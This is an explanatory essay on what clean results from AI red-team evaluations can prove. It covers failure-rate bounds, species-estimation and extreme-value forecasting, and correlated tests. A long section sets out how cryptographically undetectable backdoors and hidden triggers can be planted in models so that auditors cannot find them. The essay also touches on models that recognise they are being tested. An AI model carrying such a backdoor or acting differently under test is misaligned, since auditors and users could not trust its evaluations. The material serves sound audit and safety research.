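The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how rare the failure would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. A model that answers one such prompt in 100 harmfully would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time. A model that does so once in 1,000 would produce one 59% of the time. For a rate of one in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 prompts to reduce the chance of a misleading clean result to 5%.

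The same arithmetic shows how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the question is whether a model fails once in 100 prompts or once in 200. A run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the question is whether it fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

### Behaviours seen exactly once

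The rule of three uses only the number of tests. An auditor can learn more from the behaviours that did appear, with a method ecologists use to estimate their chance of finding a new species.

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 coding sessions, each with at most one failure, and finds 30 kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once. Now set aside one session at random. It shows something absent from the other 999 only if its failure is one of those 30, and the chance of that is 30 in 1,000. The chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure should be about the same, 3%. In general, if $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in $n$ runs,

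$$P(\text{next run shows something new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzers, which test software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. He treated each different path that an input took through the program as a species. In one test, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image library in 12 hours, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, after a total of 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

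No input had crashed the library, so any crash would have counted as something new. The chance of a crash on the next input could therefore be no higher than the chance of a new path. An estimate of the chance of a new path gives a tester some basis for deciding when to stop, unlike the time since the last discovery. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimate implied that the next would take about 15 minutes.

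The estimate assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same source. Fuzzers break this assumption because they build new inputs from earlier ones that proved interesting. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, but related forecasts sometimes failed. Ten minutes into the image library test, one forecast was that the fuzzer would execute 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute. It executed 83.3%, because it had suddenly reached a new part of the program. The estimate also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

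Auditors of language models have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. If they put every deceptive answer into one category, all those after the first count as "known", and the estimate falls even though the model hasn't changed.

They may also be tempted to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold $u$. In a simplified version, the bettor starts with one unit of money, which after $t$ sessions has become

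$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 + u - N_i),$$

where $N_i$ is 1 if session $i$ shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. With $u = 0.1$, each session without a new failure adds 10% to the money, and each new failure destroys 90% of it. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game does not favour the bettor, who then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 10%. With no new failures at all, this takes 32 sessions, only three more than the 29 that the rule of three requires for the same threshold.

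Real agents need far more testing, because new failures keep appearing. Li and colleagues tried their full method on records of real coding sessions, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. They ran 1,000 trials, drawing sessions at random in each. The bound on the chance of a new kind of failure stayed above the true value throughout 97.3% of the trials, against a target of 95%. But it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below one in ten. Li and colleagues note that their method treats all failures alike, so the 10% might include a trivial formatting error or a deleted database.

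### Forecasting from the extremes

Extreme-value statistics concerns the largest values in a sample, and engineers use it to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. Researchers have used it in both malware analysis and AI auditing to forecast what more testing would reveal.

In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled how malware reveals information during a sandbox run. They recorded system calls, executed code and data access, and matched these to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They fitted an extreme-value model to estimate the chance that a longer run would reveal more. At a 95% confidence level, the estimate was 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection*, from Higher Education Press, adds that the study covered 111,747 samples, that over 90%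 of the useful information appeared within three minutes, and that the chance of learning more was still 5.6% after ten.

Küchler and colleagues had measured a similar early plateau in code coverage, which gives these estimates some independent support. But the decline after three minutes is slow. If the 5.6% applies equally to every sample, about 6,300 of them would still show something new if run for longer than ten minutes. The model also doesn't cover what would appear only if the sandbox were changed.

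In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how a language model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. Their method uses the fact that a model can give a harmless answer to a query and still have had some chance of giving a harmful one.

1. For each test query, measure the probability $p$ of a harmful answer. The researchers usually calculated this from the model's own probabilities for a particular harmful sentence, and sometimes sampled many answers to the same query.
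2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory suggests that in this range, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

Suppose the line implies that $-\ln p$ for the worst query halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 1,000 queries has $-\ln p = 4$, it produces a harmful answer about 2% of the time. The worst of 10,000 would do so about 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%. An auditor who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries and found them all harmless would have had no warning of this.

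The researchers tested their forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, this rose to 86%. However, the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

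Jones and colleagues could check their method only because the larger query sets were small enough to run. Real use may involve billions of queries, and no one has a set of that size to compare against. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the results do not show how well the method works when users start asking for different things.

The method gets its extra information from near misses, which language models produce and most malware does not. For example, a program that checks whether the date is 6 March before attacking is no closer to attacking on 5 March than on any other day.

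### When the estimates fail

All these methods extrapolate from the tests to real use, so they fail if the tests don't represent real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks may be closer to what deliberate attackers write, but a sample of ordinary conversations can't show whether they are. A clean result on one kind of prompt puts no upper limit on failures with another kind unless the auditor can say how the two are related. Similarly, most yeast gene deletions look harmless in rich medium, but many of them slow growth under some other condition.

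The natural remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that replaying real usage with a new model gave informative estimates of how often it would misbehave after release, and better estimates than production conversations chosen for their difficulty. In these replays, the new model's awareness of being tested was also much closer to its level in real use than it was in traditional tests. Public collections of conversations gave informative estimates too, which is the most useful finding for outside auditors.

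Tests can also be less independent than their number suggests. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. If each template produces $m$ prompts, and the results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

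independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 clean tests count as about 2,900. The upper bound on failures in a billion uses rises from 300,000 to about a million. This is a rule of thumb, but the direction of the correction is certain. An expert who adapts each prompt to the previous answer produces even less independent evidence. In Kaur's view, a hundred such prompts make up a single trial.

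These estimates give no warning of a hidden trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt begins with a particular sequence of ten fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. A random sequence matches with probability $10^{-50}$. The $3/n$ bound remains true, because the model almost never fails in ordinary use, but someone who knows the trigger can make it fail every time. Good-Turing has nothing to count, and the ten riskiest queries in an extreme-value forecast contain no sign of the trigger. A malware analyst who suspects that a program checks the date can test every day of the year, but there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

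### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some backdoors, an auditor cannot realistically hope to find such a trigger, even with a better search or by inspecting the weights. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse a decision by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

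Their first proof uses digital signatures and concerns auditors with black-box access. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and others can check the signature but cannot feasibly forge one. The company adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in the minor digits of the application and reverses the decision if it finds one. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works with any model, but someone who could read the model's internals might notice the added check.

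The second proof covers auditors who can read everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models. One of these, called random Fourier features, computes many numbers of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $x$ is the input and $g$ and $b$ are random. Training adjusts only how the model combines these numbers into a decision. An honest company draws each $g$ from an ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one draws it from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern, so that $g \cdot k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half for a secret key $k$. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

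$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot (x+k) + b)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big).$$

Every number changes sign, so the decision does too. There is no extra check for an auditor to find. The only irregularity is that the random numbers are very slightly less random than they should be.

"Undetectable" here means that no procedure that runs in a feasible time can tell an altered model from a clean one appreciably better than guessing. An auditor with unlimited computing power could tell them apart. The proof also assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard but have not proved it. A similar construction for small neural networks with one hidden layer relies on a different assumption.

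AI systems have recently made progress against some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The backdoor proof depends on unstructured lattices, so it appears to still hold.

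Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the white-box backdoor is practical to build, using two ordinary scientific programming libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between altered and clean models. Those tests add little to the claim that detection is infeasible, which rests on the proof, because a better test might find a difference.

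Extending the result to language models is harder. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to hide a backdoor from white-box auditors, whatever the training method. The developer must obfuscate the finished model, which means rewriting it so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. The paper also suggests how to adapt the idea to language models. An auditor who receives an obfuscated model has reason to be suspicious, unless honest developers obfuscate theirs too. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) similarly concludes that defence is impossible for families of models rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Neither result shows that an ordinary language model with readable weights can hide a backdoor from every feasible audit.

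An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger rule only by choosing how to label training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, an auditor can learn it too by training a model on the same number of labelled examples, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this argument. But the auditor needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who has found nothing has none. The proof therefore helps an auditor work out the full rule after an incident, but not notice the backdoor in the first place.

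A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows that this is possible when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. As a simple example, suppose the correct answers satisfy $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. To get the answer for $x$, the user can pick $r$ at random, ask the model about $x + r$ and $r$ separately, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither question contains the attacker's altered input. Few questions people ask a language model have answers with this kind of structure.

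These proofs matter most when an auditor distrusts whoever trained the model, because someone has to plant each of the backdoors. Evidence about the training can then be more useful than further tests of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a trainer could prove it had followed the agreed procedure, including where its random numbers came from.

### Reporting a clean result

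Developers seldom publish enough for a reader to calculate even the simplest bound. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both a count of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. That result, from the model card for Claude 2, is a count of prompts. The developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts evaluators judged at least one response more harmful than a refusal. Readers cannot work out from this what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

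*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes similar problems with reported zeros. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, so a zero means something different in each result. A 0% reported without a denominator might also be a small number rounded down.

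An honest negative report should cover at least four things, shown here with invented examples.

| What to state | Example | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions tested | Conversations drawn at random from one month of real use, all in English and without tools | Whether the result applies to their own use |
| Access | Inputs and outputs only | Which methods the auditors could not try |
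| Effort | 10,000 prompts from separate users, one answer each, no failures; 200 hours of expert attempts | How large the remaining failure rate could be |
| Planted behaviours | The same procedure found 9 of 12 behaviours planted in other models, and raised false alarms about 1 of 10 clean models | Whether the auditors would have noticed a problem |

The planted behaviours are the counterpart of the essential genes in the MELK experiments, which showed that the test could detect a necessary gene. They also let a reader calculate how much a clean result should count. If the procedure raises an alarm about a share $q_1$ of models with a hidden behaviour and a share $q_0$ of models without one, then after a clean result

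$$\text{new odds of a hidden behaviour} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}.$$

In the invented example, $q_1$ is 0.75 and $q_0$ is 0.1, so a clean result should reduce a 10% suspicion to about 3%. With the 35.5% success rate of AuditBench's chat-only agent, and assuming no false alarms, it would fall only to 6.7%. Catching more planted behaviours does not help much if the procedure also flags nearly every safe model. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, for which a clean result reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third.

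The calculation assumes that a real hidden behaviour is about as easy to find as the planted ones. It will be too optimistic if the model under audit recognises tests and the models with planted behaviours do not. The audit report should therefore list the planted behaviours that the procedure missed as well as those it found. If all three missed behaviours in the example needed a secret phrase to trigger them, readers would know that the clean result is almost no evidence against hidden behaviours of that kind.
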